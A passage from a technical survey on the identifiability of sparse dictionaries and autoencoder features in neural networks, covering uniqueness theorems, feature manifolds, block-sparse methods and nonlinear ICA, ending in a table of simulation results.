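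In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) study the objective that practical methods use. They fix the atoms to length 1 and score each dictionary by the smallest total L1 norm of codes that reproduce the data exactly. When the codes are random, the dictionary is complete with low enough coherence, and there are about m log m data vectors, they show that the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability, meaning that any slight change to its atoms increases this norm. The result holds even if many of the data vectors are not sparse at all.

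Knowing that the true dictionary is a local minimum is a much weaker guarantee than uniqueness. A descent method that starts near the true dictionary will find it, but one that starts elsewhere may stop at another minimum. In two dimensions, Gribonval and Schnass found almost no false minima when the atoms were far enough apart, but they did not prove this for higher dimensions.

*Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for a local minimum. The condition allows on the order of 1/μ² active atoms, where μ is the coherence, compared with 1/μ in the worst-case guarantee for a known dictionary. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to overcomplete dictionaries but requires far more data. For well-spread atoms, the number of vectors required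 grows as m⁵k/d². With m = 4,096 atoms, d = 768 dimensions and k = 40 active atoms, that is about 8 × 10¹³ vectors, ignoring constant factors.

### Algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries

In 2013 two research teams found fast algorithms that provably learn overcomplete dictionaries by comparing activation vectors. If atoms overlap little, two vectors with a large inner product probably share an active atom. Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, connect such pairs in a graph and look for groups in which almost all vectors are connected to each other. When supports are random, these groups mostly consist of vectors with exactly one atom in common. A singular value decomposition finds that atom because it is the direction in which the group is most spread out.

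*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives a similar method that allows more active atoms and less regular supports. Its main result allows atoms to occur together more often than chance, but only by a constant factor. Real features could easily exceed a modest factor. Suppose a feature for San Francisco and one for the Golden Gate Bridge are each active on one token in 1,000. If they were independent, they would occur together on one token in a million, so if they actually occur together on one in 2,000, the factor is 500.

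Both methods are also sensitive to the signs of the coefficients. If two vectors each have k active atoms and share none, their inner product is the sum of k² small overlaps. Random signs make these overlaps largely cancel. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.0325. At that coherence, with coefficients of size 1 and random signs, the sum is typically about 0.16 for k = 5, well below the 1 that a shared atom contributes. For k = 40 it is about 1.3, so the signal is lost. Without random signs, the sum can reach 0.81 for k = 5 and 52 for k = 40.

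The main theorems assume coefficients that average to zero, so they are a poor match for autoencoders with non-negative codes. Arora and colleagues have a second theorem without that assumption, but it allows k to grow only as about the fourth root of m or d, whichever is smaller. At this size, the fourth root of m is 8 and that of d is 5.3.

The algorithms' first estimates are approximate. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues refine them in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013) by alternately updating the codes and the dictionary, much as K-SVD does. They prove that each round at least halves the bound on the error, provided that every atom starts within 1/(2592k²) of its true position. For k = 40, that distance is about 0.0000002.

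The table compares the main guarantees, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Result | Dictionary | Codes | Vectors needed | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillar and Sommer | spark above 2k | random coefficients on every support | (k + 1) × C(m, k) | unique |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | independent atoms in any two observed supports | supports that isolate each atom | m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m | unique up to noise |
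| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | complete | random | m log m | unique |
| Spielman and colleagues, ER-SpUD | complete | random, k up to √m | m² log² m | algorithm finds it |
| Gribonval and Schnass | complete, low coherence | random | m log m | local minimum |
| Agarwal and colleagues, clustering | overcomplete, low coherence | random supports, k up to the fourth root of m or d | m log m | algorithm finds it approximately |
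| Arora and colleagues, main theorem | overcomplete, low coherence | limited co-occurrence, k up to √d or m^(2/5) | m²/k² + mk² | algorithm finds it |
| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating | restricted isometry | random supports, k up to the sixth root of d | m² | algorithm finds it from a close start |

The limit on k restricts the overcomplete algorithms much more than the amount of data does, especially once the constants are included. With 4,096 atoms, m² is about 17 million, which is little data by the standards of autoencoder training. But the clustering theorem requires k to be below a small constant times the cube root of m/1536, and that cube root is less than 1.4 here. The alternating theorem would need more than 2.5 billion dimensions even for a single active atom. These constants come from the proofs and are a poor guide to when the algorithms fail in practice, but they do mean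 that none of the guarantees covers an autoencoder of realistic size.

### Atoms that always fire together

Two examples show how recovery can fail without diversity. Both use the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart and are active only together.

In the first, the coefficients always have the ratio 2 to 1. Every activation vector is then a multiple of 2a₁ + a₂ = (2.6, 0.8), so all the data lie on one line. A single atom along this line, 17 degrees from a₁ and 36 degrees from a₂, reproduces every vector. This description is also sparser than the true code, with one active atom instead of two and an L1 norm of 2.72 instead of 3. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will recover a₁ and a₂, and every run will find the same merged atom.

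Two features that occur together on every input can reasonably be considered one feature. But if they always occur together only in the training data, say because those data contain one kind of text, an atom that merges them will be wrong for inputs where they occur separately.

If the strengths vary, with ratios anywhere between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, the data fill part of a plane and one atom is no longer enough. But if coefficients can be negative, any two non-parallel directions in the plane reproduce all the vectors with two active atoms, so the data determine the plane but not the atoms. In terms of Spielman and colleagues' argument, combining the two rows of coefficients no longer adds nonzero entries, because both atoms are active in the same vectors.

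Requiring non-negative coefficients narrows the set of possible dictionaries. A non-negative sum of two atoms lies between them, so the learned atoms have to enclose the data. Measured from a₁, the data directions run from 17 to 36 degrees, so one learned atom must be at 17 degrees or below and the other at 36 or above. The true atoms, at 0 and 53 degrees, satisfy this, but so do many other pairs. Because atoms that are closer together need smaller coefficients, an L1 penalty then selects the narrowest pair, whose atoms, at 17 and 36 degrees, are both mixtures of the true atoms.

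The narrowest pair gets closer to the atoms as the ratios become more extreme. If the ratios range from 20:1 to 1:20, each direction in the pair is only about 2 degrees from its atom. If each atom is sometimes active alone, the edges of the data are the atoms.

*BLISS* (2026) describes a condition for complete dictionaries, called sufficient scattering, that measures this kind of variety without assuming random codes. It applies after each atom's coefficients are rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1 over the dataset. For every unit vector in the space of codes, the absolute inner products between that vector and all the codes must then add up to at least 1, with equality only along the axes. If this holds and the data span all dimensions, the true dictionary is the only solution of a certain volume-minimisation problem, up to order and scale.

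For the codes (2, 1) and (1, 2), the sum in the direction (0.71, −0.71) is only 0.47, so the condition fails. Adding the codes (6, 0) and (0, 6), each of which has only one active atom, raises the sum to 1.10, and the condition then holds in every direction.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the plain autoencoder's loss with non-negative codes and an ideal encoder. He shows that any local minimum must satisfy a condition comparing the angles between atoms with the range that the other coefficients cover while one atom is off. If each feature is active alone at least once and inactive at least half of the time, the condition holds for any angles. If two features are never both off, it fails when their atoms point in similar enough directions, because partly merging them then reduces the loss. When he trained two-atom dictionaries on such data, the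 features were stable only where the condition held.

### From a trained autoencoder to the network's features

To conclude that an autoencoder has found a network's features, one needs the conditions for uniqueness and several others that the theorems leave out. The argument has seven premises:

1. Sparse linear structure: apart from a small error, each activation vector is a fixed offset plus a sum of at most k atoms from one dictionary.
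2. Well-separated atoms: atoms that occur together are far enough from linear dependence that each vector has only one sparse code, even with the error.
3. Diverse supports: the data combine the atoms in enough different ways, and with sufficiently varied strengths, to isolate each one.
4. Correct dictionary size and sparsity level: the autoencoder has as many latents as there are atoms and the right number of them are active.
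5. Successful optimisation: training reaches a dictionary that fits the data about as well as the true one, with codes as sparse.
6. An adequate encoder: the encoder computes the right code for each vector.
7. Use by the network: the network's own later computation depends on these components.

If all seven premises hold, the autoencoder's atoms and activations are the network's features, up to order and scale. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so an autoencoder may still find the right atoms when a premise fails, but we would then need something other than these theorems to show that it had.

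The premises also depend on each other. "Correct size" in premise 4 only makes sense if premise 1 is true, since otherwise there is no true number of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar's result relaxes the size requirement, since some atoms are still recovered when the dictionary is too large, but it still assumes a known k. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) goes further by comparing dictionaries that differ in both size and sparsity level.

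Reconstruction error gives partial evidence for premise 5. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem applies to a dictionary learned by any algorithm, as long as the dictionary has a suitable size and fits every vector closely enough with sparse codes. The required closeness depends on constants that are hard to compute for large dictionaries. A low average error is also weaker than the theorem's requirement, because a few rare features could be badly reconstructed without affecting the average much.

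Premise 6 can fail even when the dictionary is good. On Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, the sets of active atoms that the autoencoders' encoders chose overlapped by only 49% between runs, compared with 91% for the sets that orthogonal matching pursuit chose with the same dictionaries. This may not matter to someone who uses the atoms only as directions, but the codes also need to be right if the activations are read as a list of what the network represents on a given input.

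Premise 7 is different because no theorem about activation vectors can establish it. If data have sparse codes in a dictionary Ψ and a matrix Φ compresses the data, the compressed vectors have the same codes in the dictionary ΦΨ. Under the usual conditions, dictionary learning will recover those codes even if Φ is random. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this by compressing 16 × 16 pixel image patches to half their size with a random matrix. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches produced the familiar edge-like patterns of image dictionaries.

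A random matrix contains no information about edges, so the structure must have come from the images. A layer of a language model could pass on structure from its input text in the same way, which may partly explain why Bricken and colleagues found readable latents in a transformer with random weights. Showing that a network uses a component requires a different test, such as changing the component and measuring the effect on the output.

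## Whether network representations fit the sparse linear model

The uniqueness theorems apply to a real network only if its activation vectors are close to sparse sums of fixed directions. Whether they are depends on what training does to the network, so dictionary learning theory alone cannot establish it.

### From classification to linear representations

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that training a network to classify can be enough to make its representations linear in the latent factors behind its inputs. They suppose that an unknown nonlinear process g generates each input from a list of latent factors z, such as which objects an image contains. The network applies another nonlinear function f, so its representation is f(g(z)). Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the two nonlinearities cancel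 out. If f and a linear classifier on top of it reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classification), then f(g(z)) is a linear function of z. The next section covers other theorems on nonlinear mixing.

The representation is then Φz for some matrix Φ. If z is sparse, this is the sparse linear model with Φ as the dictionary, and sparse coding could recover the factors under the conditions already described. In a small demonstration, Klindt and colleagues also found that an image-recognition network's representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball was close to its representation of a picture showing both. The effect was statistically significant over ten such examples but did not appear in raw pixels.

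Predicting the next token is also classification with a linear last step, so the theorem is relevant to language models, but its assumptions fit them poorly. It requires as many dimensions as factors, which rules out superposition. It also assumes the factors are dense points on a sphere, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The theorem also describes the exact optimum, which real training does not reach, and it concerns the layer just before the classifier, while researchers usually train autoencoders on earlier layers.

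Sums also lose information about which features belong to the same object. "Blue" + "triangle" + "red" + "square" is the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red. A network that can tell these two cases apart must represent something more, such as separate features for "blue triangle" and "red triangle".

### Features with more than one dimension

Some factors, such as the day of the week or the orientation of a curve, are cyclic and do not fit naturally on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that either vary independently or form a mixture. In a mixture, one group is zero on some share of the inputs. Latitude and longitude could vary independently, so a feature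 for location might reduce to two simple ones. A feature for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed would be a mixture. A full circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other under any rotation of the plane.

Real data never meet the definitions of reducible and irreducible features exactly, so two scores measure how closely a feature fits them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the feature's two parts over all rotations, and is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

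To find candidates, they grouped autoencoder atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or the search missed them.

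Two larger models also use such circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about which day of the week falls a given number of days after another, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues then replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

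A ring of points in a plane does not by itself contradict the sparse linear model. The five features in the pentagon example also lay on a circle, and each was an ordinary feature with its own direction. Seven directions in a plane, one active at a time, would give a ring of weekdays. The ring counts against the model only if the positions between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's activation towards the previous and the next day, which suggests that these positions are meaningful.

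Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this further, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states, one for each day of the week. When they moved an early-layer activation evenly around the ring, later activations changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "notably dusty" had a similar effect. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days pulled activations towards the centre of the ring, but not around it.

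A code with one of seven directions active at varying strength therefore fits weekdays well. The directions are not well separated, since neighbours are about 51 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.62). Treating them as seven unrelated atoms also leaves out their order. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

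### How many atoms a circle takes

Suppose a feature varies continuously, and its activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The dictionary has n atoms at equal angles, and only one can be active at a time. The reconstruction error is largest for vectors halfway between two atoms, where it is sin(180°/n). Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. Reducing the error tenfold requires about ten times as many atoms on a circle, and about a hundred times as many on the surface of a sphere.

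If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms, one in each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every vector exactly. Adding more atoms still reduces the L1 penalty. The vector at 45 degrees needs a coefficient of 0.71 on each of two axis atoms, for a total of 1.41, but it would need a coefficient of only 1 on an atom pointing in its own direction. With n evenly spaced atoms, if the two nearest atoms reconstruct each vector exactly, the coefficients add up to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average.

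| Atoms | Largest error, one active atom | Average sum of coefficients, two active atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.006 |
| 315 | 0.01 | 1.00003 |

The average approaches 1 without reaching it, so every additional atom helps a little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) The larger autoencoders "tiled" the circle with latents that each covered a shorter arc, and had slightly lower loss.

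Common curved features may use up latents that could otherwise represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and a feature's loss with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, using ten times as many latents yields only 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

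They leave open whether this happens in practice, and their experiments give a reason to doubt it. When the vectors also varied in length, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably because their latents switch on above a fixed threshold. When all vectors have the same length, a high threshold limits a latent to a narrow arc, but a longer vector in a neighbouring direction also exceeds that threshold. The circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in radius, so this may be the more realistic case. An autoencoder that keeps the k largest latents has no fixed threshold and might behave differently.

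### How trained dictionaries represent curved sets

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied activation vectors that are sums of points from a few curved sets. In their terms, a dictionary captures a curved set if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a given error. They prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a set in this sense if reconstruction is accurate, k atoms span the k-dimensional space containing the set, and the dictionary meets the coherence condition for k active atoms. For a circle, k is 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3.

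The alternative is tiling, which can take two forms. In shattering, different atoms cover different regions of the curved set with almost no overlap. In dilution, the sets of active atoms overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole curved set. On synthetic data, autoencoders moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased.

They then trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and years, adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied. The autoencoders preserved the curved shapes but diluted them across many latents.

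This may not always be a failure. Some of the year latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. If the model represents a year partly by its last digit and its decade, these latents are correct, and "year" is a combination of several features.

Bhalla and colleagues partly reassembled the curved sets by grouping latents that, after accounting for the other latents, tend to fire together or exclude each other. Cosine similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the groups. Bhalla and colleagues regard any grouping after training as a workaround, because many latents respond to mixtures of things.

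### Blocks and convex mixtures

A dictionary could instead use small subspaces as its units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups atoms into blocks of b directions and limits the number of active blocks. The coefficients within an active block are unrestricted, so a two-dimensional block can represent a whole circle. Rotating the directions within a block doesn't change the subspace it spans, so only the subspace can be identified with a feature.

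On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block matching a feature reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of that feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. The data came from the model that the method assumes, so this result cannot show that networks work this way. More informative evidence comes from DINOv3, a vision model, where blocks of two to four dimensions described activations in fewer bits than single directions did at the same accuracy. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

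Blocks save bits partly because there are fewer active items to specify. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes 148 bits, while specifying 48 of 12,288 separate atoms takes 449. But if the network did not use the directions in a block together, larger errors or wasted coefficients would cancel out this saving.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on synthetic data. Blocks again reproduced more of the variance than an ordinary autoencoder of the same size (77% compared with 36%). But some curved features split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and up to three one-dimensional features could share a three-dimensional block. When the dictionary contained blocks of several sizes, training failed to match the blocks to the right features.

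Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different geometry. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, each activation vector is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of reference points called archetypes. For an image patch showing a rabbit, one part might average archetypes for animals, another for positions and a third for depths. A concept is then a bounded region, whereas in the sparse linear model a concept's coefficient can grow without limit.

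The proposal is based on how transformers combine vectors. Each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. But these vectors depend on the input, so the argument does not establish a fixed set of archetypes, and it leaves out the MLP layers. On DINOv2, an earlier vision model, about ten archetypes per image matched the accuracy of an autoencoder with 32,000 atoms. The comparison is uneven because each image had its own archetypes, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

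Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer generally do not determine the parts. For example, adding one point from each of three line segments can produce a regular hexagon, but so can adding one point from each of two triangles. We therefore cannot tell from the hexagon alone whether there are three factors with two archetypes each or two factors with three. The paper suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such possibilities.

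### Flat patches as an approximation

The sparse linear model may still be a useful approximation where features are curved. On the circle, 32 atoms keep errors below 10%, and an atom that responds to a narrow range of orientations is enough to detect curves in that range. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly judge directions, groups and other units by whether they capture the distinction under study.

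When atoms approximate an evenly covered circle, rotating them all by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries fit the data equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why training runs produce different dictionaries.

The strongest recent evidence for fixed directions comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of increasing size on two text-embedding models. If there are true atoms, larger dictionaries should contain the atoms in smaller ones and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. This is hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary, but tiling could produce some of the same persistence. For example, every atom in an 8-atom tiling of a circle is within 7.5 degrees of one in a 24-atom tiling. Their activations would differ more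 than their directions, because latents in the finer tiling fire on shorter arcs.

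## What can be recovered when the mixing is nonlinear

The sparse linear model assumes that components add up. A more general model drops this assumption and writes the data as

X = g(Z)

where X is the vector of observed variables, Z is a list of latent variables, and g is an unknown "mixing" function. A latent variable here means an unobserved quantity behind the data, such as the colour of an object in a photograph, and not a hidden unit of an autoencoder. The linear model is the case g(Z) = DZ + b.

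### Why independence is not enough

If g is linear, statistical independence can replace sparsity as an assumption. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the latent variables up to order and scale if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and g is an invertible matrix. If g is nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to recover them.

Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let A be their sum, and let B be the position of Z₁ within the range that the sum allows. For Z₁ = 0.2 and Z₂ = 0.6, the sum is 0.8, so Z₁ could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and B is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For any given sum, Z₁ is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, so B is uniform and independent of A. Replacing A by its percentile, which is 0.32 here, makes it uniform too. The new pair of variables, with values (0.32, 0.25) in this example, has the same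 distribution as the original pair, and each pair can be computed from the other. Any data generated from Z₁ and Z₂ could therefore have come from the new pair through a different g, even though each new variable mixes Z₁ and Z₂.

Darmois published a general version of this construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended it slightly in 1999. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that one can take almost any function of the observed variables and build a second variable independent of it. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the version for n variables, which replaces each observed variable with its percentile given the ones before it. The resulting variables are always independent, and ordering the observed variables differently gives a different solution.

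Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent variables with a probability density can be replaced in infinitely many ways by new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They concluded that recovery needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference between solutions that fit equally well, and data for which that preference is correct.

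### The usual remedies

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, such as a time index or a class label, with which the distribution of the latent variables changes. In the example above, A and B usually stop being independent if Z₁ is no longer uniform, so a second dataset with a different distribution of Z₁ would show that they are mixtures. The method may need many such changes. A theorem in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) requires n + 1 different values of the auxiliary variable to separate a block of n changing variables from the rest.

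*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) shows that interventions can also identify latent variables, even if nobody knows which variables each one targets, as long as each intervention affects only a few. If the interventions are not varied enough, the theory predicts which variables remain mixed. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses several views of the same thing, such as an X-ray and a blood sample from one patient, to recover the block of variables that the views share.

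Other methods restrict g, for example to a linear mixture followed by a separate nonlinear function for each observed variable, or to a function that preserves angles. Such restrictions fit few applications. Zheng and Zhang point out that in more than two dimensions the only angle-preserving functions are Möbius transformations, which seem too limited for most data.

All of these require extra data or knowledge of g, and researchers studying a network's activations often have neither. (They can intervene on the text a model reads, but that requires some idea of which concepts to change.)

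### Diverse dictionary learning

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what can be recovered without auxiliary information and without assuming a particular form for g. Their answer depends on which latent variables affect which observed ones.

The Jacobian of g is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂Xᵢ/∂Zⱼ, with one row for each observed variable and one column for each latent variable. The dependency structure is its support, the set of pairs (i, j) for which the derivative is nonzero at some value of Z. If X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂², the derivative with respect to Z₂ is zero only at Z₂ = 0, so X₁ depends on both latent variables. The dependency structure is a property of g and not of the distribution of Z, so the latent variables may be statistically dependent.

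For a group K of observed variables, let I_K be the set of latent variables that affect at least one of them. The first theorem compares the true model with any estimated model that gives the same distribution of data and has no more nonzero entries in its Jacobian. For any two groups K and V, and after suitable relabelling, it states that:

- Intersection: a true variable in both I_K and I_V is not a function of estimated variables that belong to only one of the sets.
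- Symmetric difference: a true variable in only one of the sets is not a function of estimated variables that belong to both.
- Complement: a true variable found only in I_K is not a function of estimated variables found only in I_V, and vice versa.

If K is an image and V is a sound recording of the same scene, comparing them would separate the latent variables that affect both from those that affect only one. Comparing more groups divides the latent variables into smaller regions, like those of a Venn diagram, but variables in the same region can remain mixed. A second theorem states that the dependency structure is recoverable up to the order of its columns.

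To recover every variable, each one needs a region of its own. Zheng and colleagues call the condition for this sufficient diversity. For each latent variable Zᵢ, there must be a group of observed variables for which at least one of the following holds:

1. Zᵢ is the only latent variable that affects one particular member of the group and none of the others.
2. Zᵢ is the only latent variable that affects all members except one particular member.
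3. Zᵢ is the only latent variable that affects every member.

In the first two cases, the group as a whole must also depend on all the latent variables. The third, called structural sparsity, comes from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022). It resembles the linear model's requirement that supports isolate each atom, but it constrains which observed variables a latent variable affects rather than which data points an atom is active in.

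### Two small structures

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each depend on Z₁ and Z₂, and X₃ depends on Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. When the group {X₁, X₂} is compared with X₃, Z₃ is the only latent variable that affects one but not the other. According to the theorem, Z₃ is isolated, while Z₁ and Z₂ stay mixed with each other because they affect exactly the same observations.

Half of this claim needs an assumption that the theorem does not list. Suppose an estimated model keeps Z₁ and Z₂ but replaces Z₃ with Z₃ + Z₁Z₂. X₃ already depends on all three variables, so the function that generates it can be adjusted to compensate. The data, the dependency structure and the number of nonzero entries all stay the same. The estimates of Z₁ and Z₂ do not depend on Z₃, as the intersection case states, but the estimate of Z₃ now depends on Z₁ and Z₂. The published proof of the symmetric-difference case treats the two sets of variables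 as independent, which does not follow from the theorem's assumptions.

Adding an independence assumption fixes this example. Suppose Z₃ is independent of Z₁ and Z₂, and the estimated model has to preserve this. Then for any fixed Z₁ and Z₂, the estimate is a one-to-one function of Z₃, and its distribution is the same whatever values Z₁ and Z₂ take. A continuous family of such functions cannot vary with Z₁ and Z₂, so the estimate depends on Z₃ alone. Similarly, Yao and colleagues state that they can identify information that views do not share if it is independent of the other latent variables.

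The same substitution works whenever every observation that depends on Zᵢ also depends on Zⱼ, because replacing Zᵢ with Zᵢ + f(Zⱼ) then adds no dependencies. So if the latent variables may be dependent, conditions 1 and 2 of sufficient diversity are not enough, and each variable must also satisfy condition 3.

In the second structure, X₁ depends on {Z₁, Z₂}, X₂ on {Z₂, Z₃} and X₃ on {Z₁, Z₃}. Each pair of observations shares exactly one latent variable, so the intersection case separates all three latent variables, and condition 3 holds. Replacing Z₂ by Z₂ + Z₁² now raises the number of dependencies from six to seven, because it makes X₂ depend on Z₁.

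### Diversity without sparsity

Each observation in the second structure depends on every latent variable except one. This pattern extends to any size. With 100 latent variables and 100 observations that each omit a different variable, 99% of the Jacobian's entries are nonzero. Condition 3 still holds, because for any two latent variables, the observation that omits the second depends on the first.

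Conversely, a sparse structure may not be diverse. If two of 100 latent variables affect the same three observed variables and no others, the two cannot be distinguished by structure alone, however few dependencies there are in total. Zheng and colleagues contrast their condition with the older anchor feature assumption, which requires each latent variable to have at least two observed variables that depend on it alone.

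If every observation depends on every latent variable, the dependency structure contains no information, but the sizes of the derivatives may still be informative. In *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, Nguyen and Fu (2025) look for the model whose Jacobian has the largest volume, subject to a limit on the sum of absolute values in each row. They prove that this identifies the latent variables if the variables' influences on the observations are varied enough. Roughly, each latent variable must strongly raise at least one observed variable and strongly lower another, so there must be at least twice as many observed variables as latent ones. This requirement is close to the sufficient scattering condition for linear dictionaries, applied to the rows of a Jacobian that can change from point to point.

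### What the Jacobian penalty prefers

In practice, nobody knows how many nonzero entries the true Jacobian has, so Zheng and colleagues add a penalty on the estimated Jacobian to the training objective. The penalty favors models with fewer dependencies. They call this dependency sparsity and describe it as a form of Occam's razor. They stress that the true structure need not be sparse, even though the method favors sparse estimates.

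This preference can also favour wrong models. The table compares four descriptions of the second structure, all of which can produce the same data.

| Latent variables | X₁, X₂ and X₃ depend on | Dependencies | Are the latent variables independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true ones | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | 6 | They may be |
| Z₂ replaced by Z₂ + Z₁² | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3} | 7 | Not in general |
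| The observations themselves | {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | Only if the observations are |
| Darmois construction | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | 6 | Always |

The penalty is higher for the second description than for the true one, but lower for the third. Requiring independent latent variables would usually exclude the third description, but not the fourth, which has the same penalty as the true one. In the example with 100 variables, the true structure has 9,900 dependencies and the Darmois construction has at most 5,050, so minimizing the penalty would give a wrong answer even if independence were required.

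The theorem excludes such models through an assumption called sufficient nonlinearity. It requires the Jacobian to vary enough between data points and, roughly, that no true dependency disappears everywhere in the estimated model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this second requirement makes the estimated Jacobian at least as dense as the true one, and they consider violations unusual, like exact cancellations in causal inference. But the models in the last two rows of the table exist for ordinary smooth functions, without any coincidence, and the penalty does not discourage them.

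The penalty is more useful when there are many more observed variables than latent variables and each observed variable depends on few latent ones. Suppose 1,000 observed variables each depend on two of ten latent variables, for a total of 2,000 dependencies. If a model used ten of the observed variables as its latent variables, those ten would have one dependency each and the other 990 could each depend on all ten, for a total of 9,910. Images may be closer to this case, since they have thousands of pixels and relatively few objects.

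### Simulations and image benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with three, four and five dimensions. They trained each variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns a probability distribution over latent variables, on 10,000 samples. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between true and estimated variables.

| Setting | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
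| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse structure, with penalty | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The same, with noise added to the data | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fully dense structure | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Hessian penalty | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
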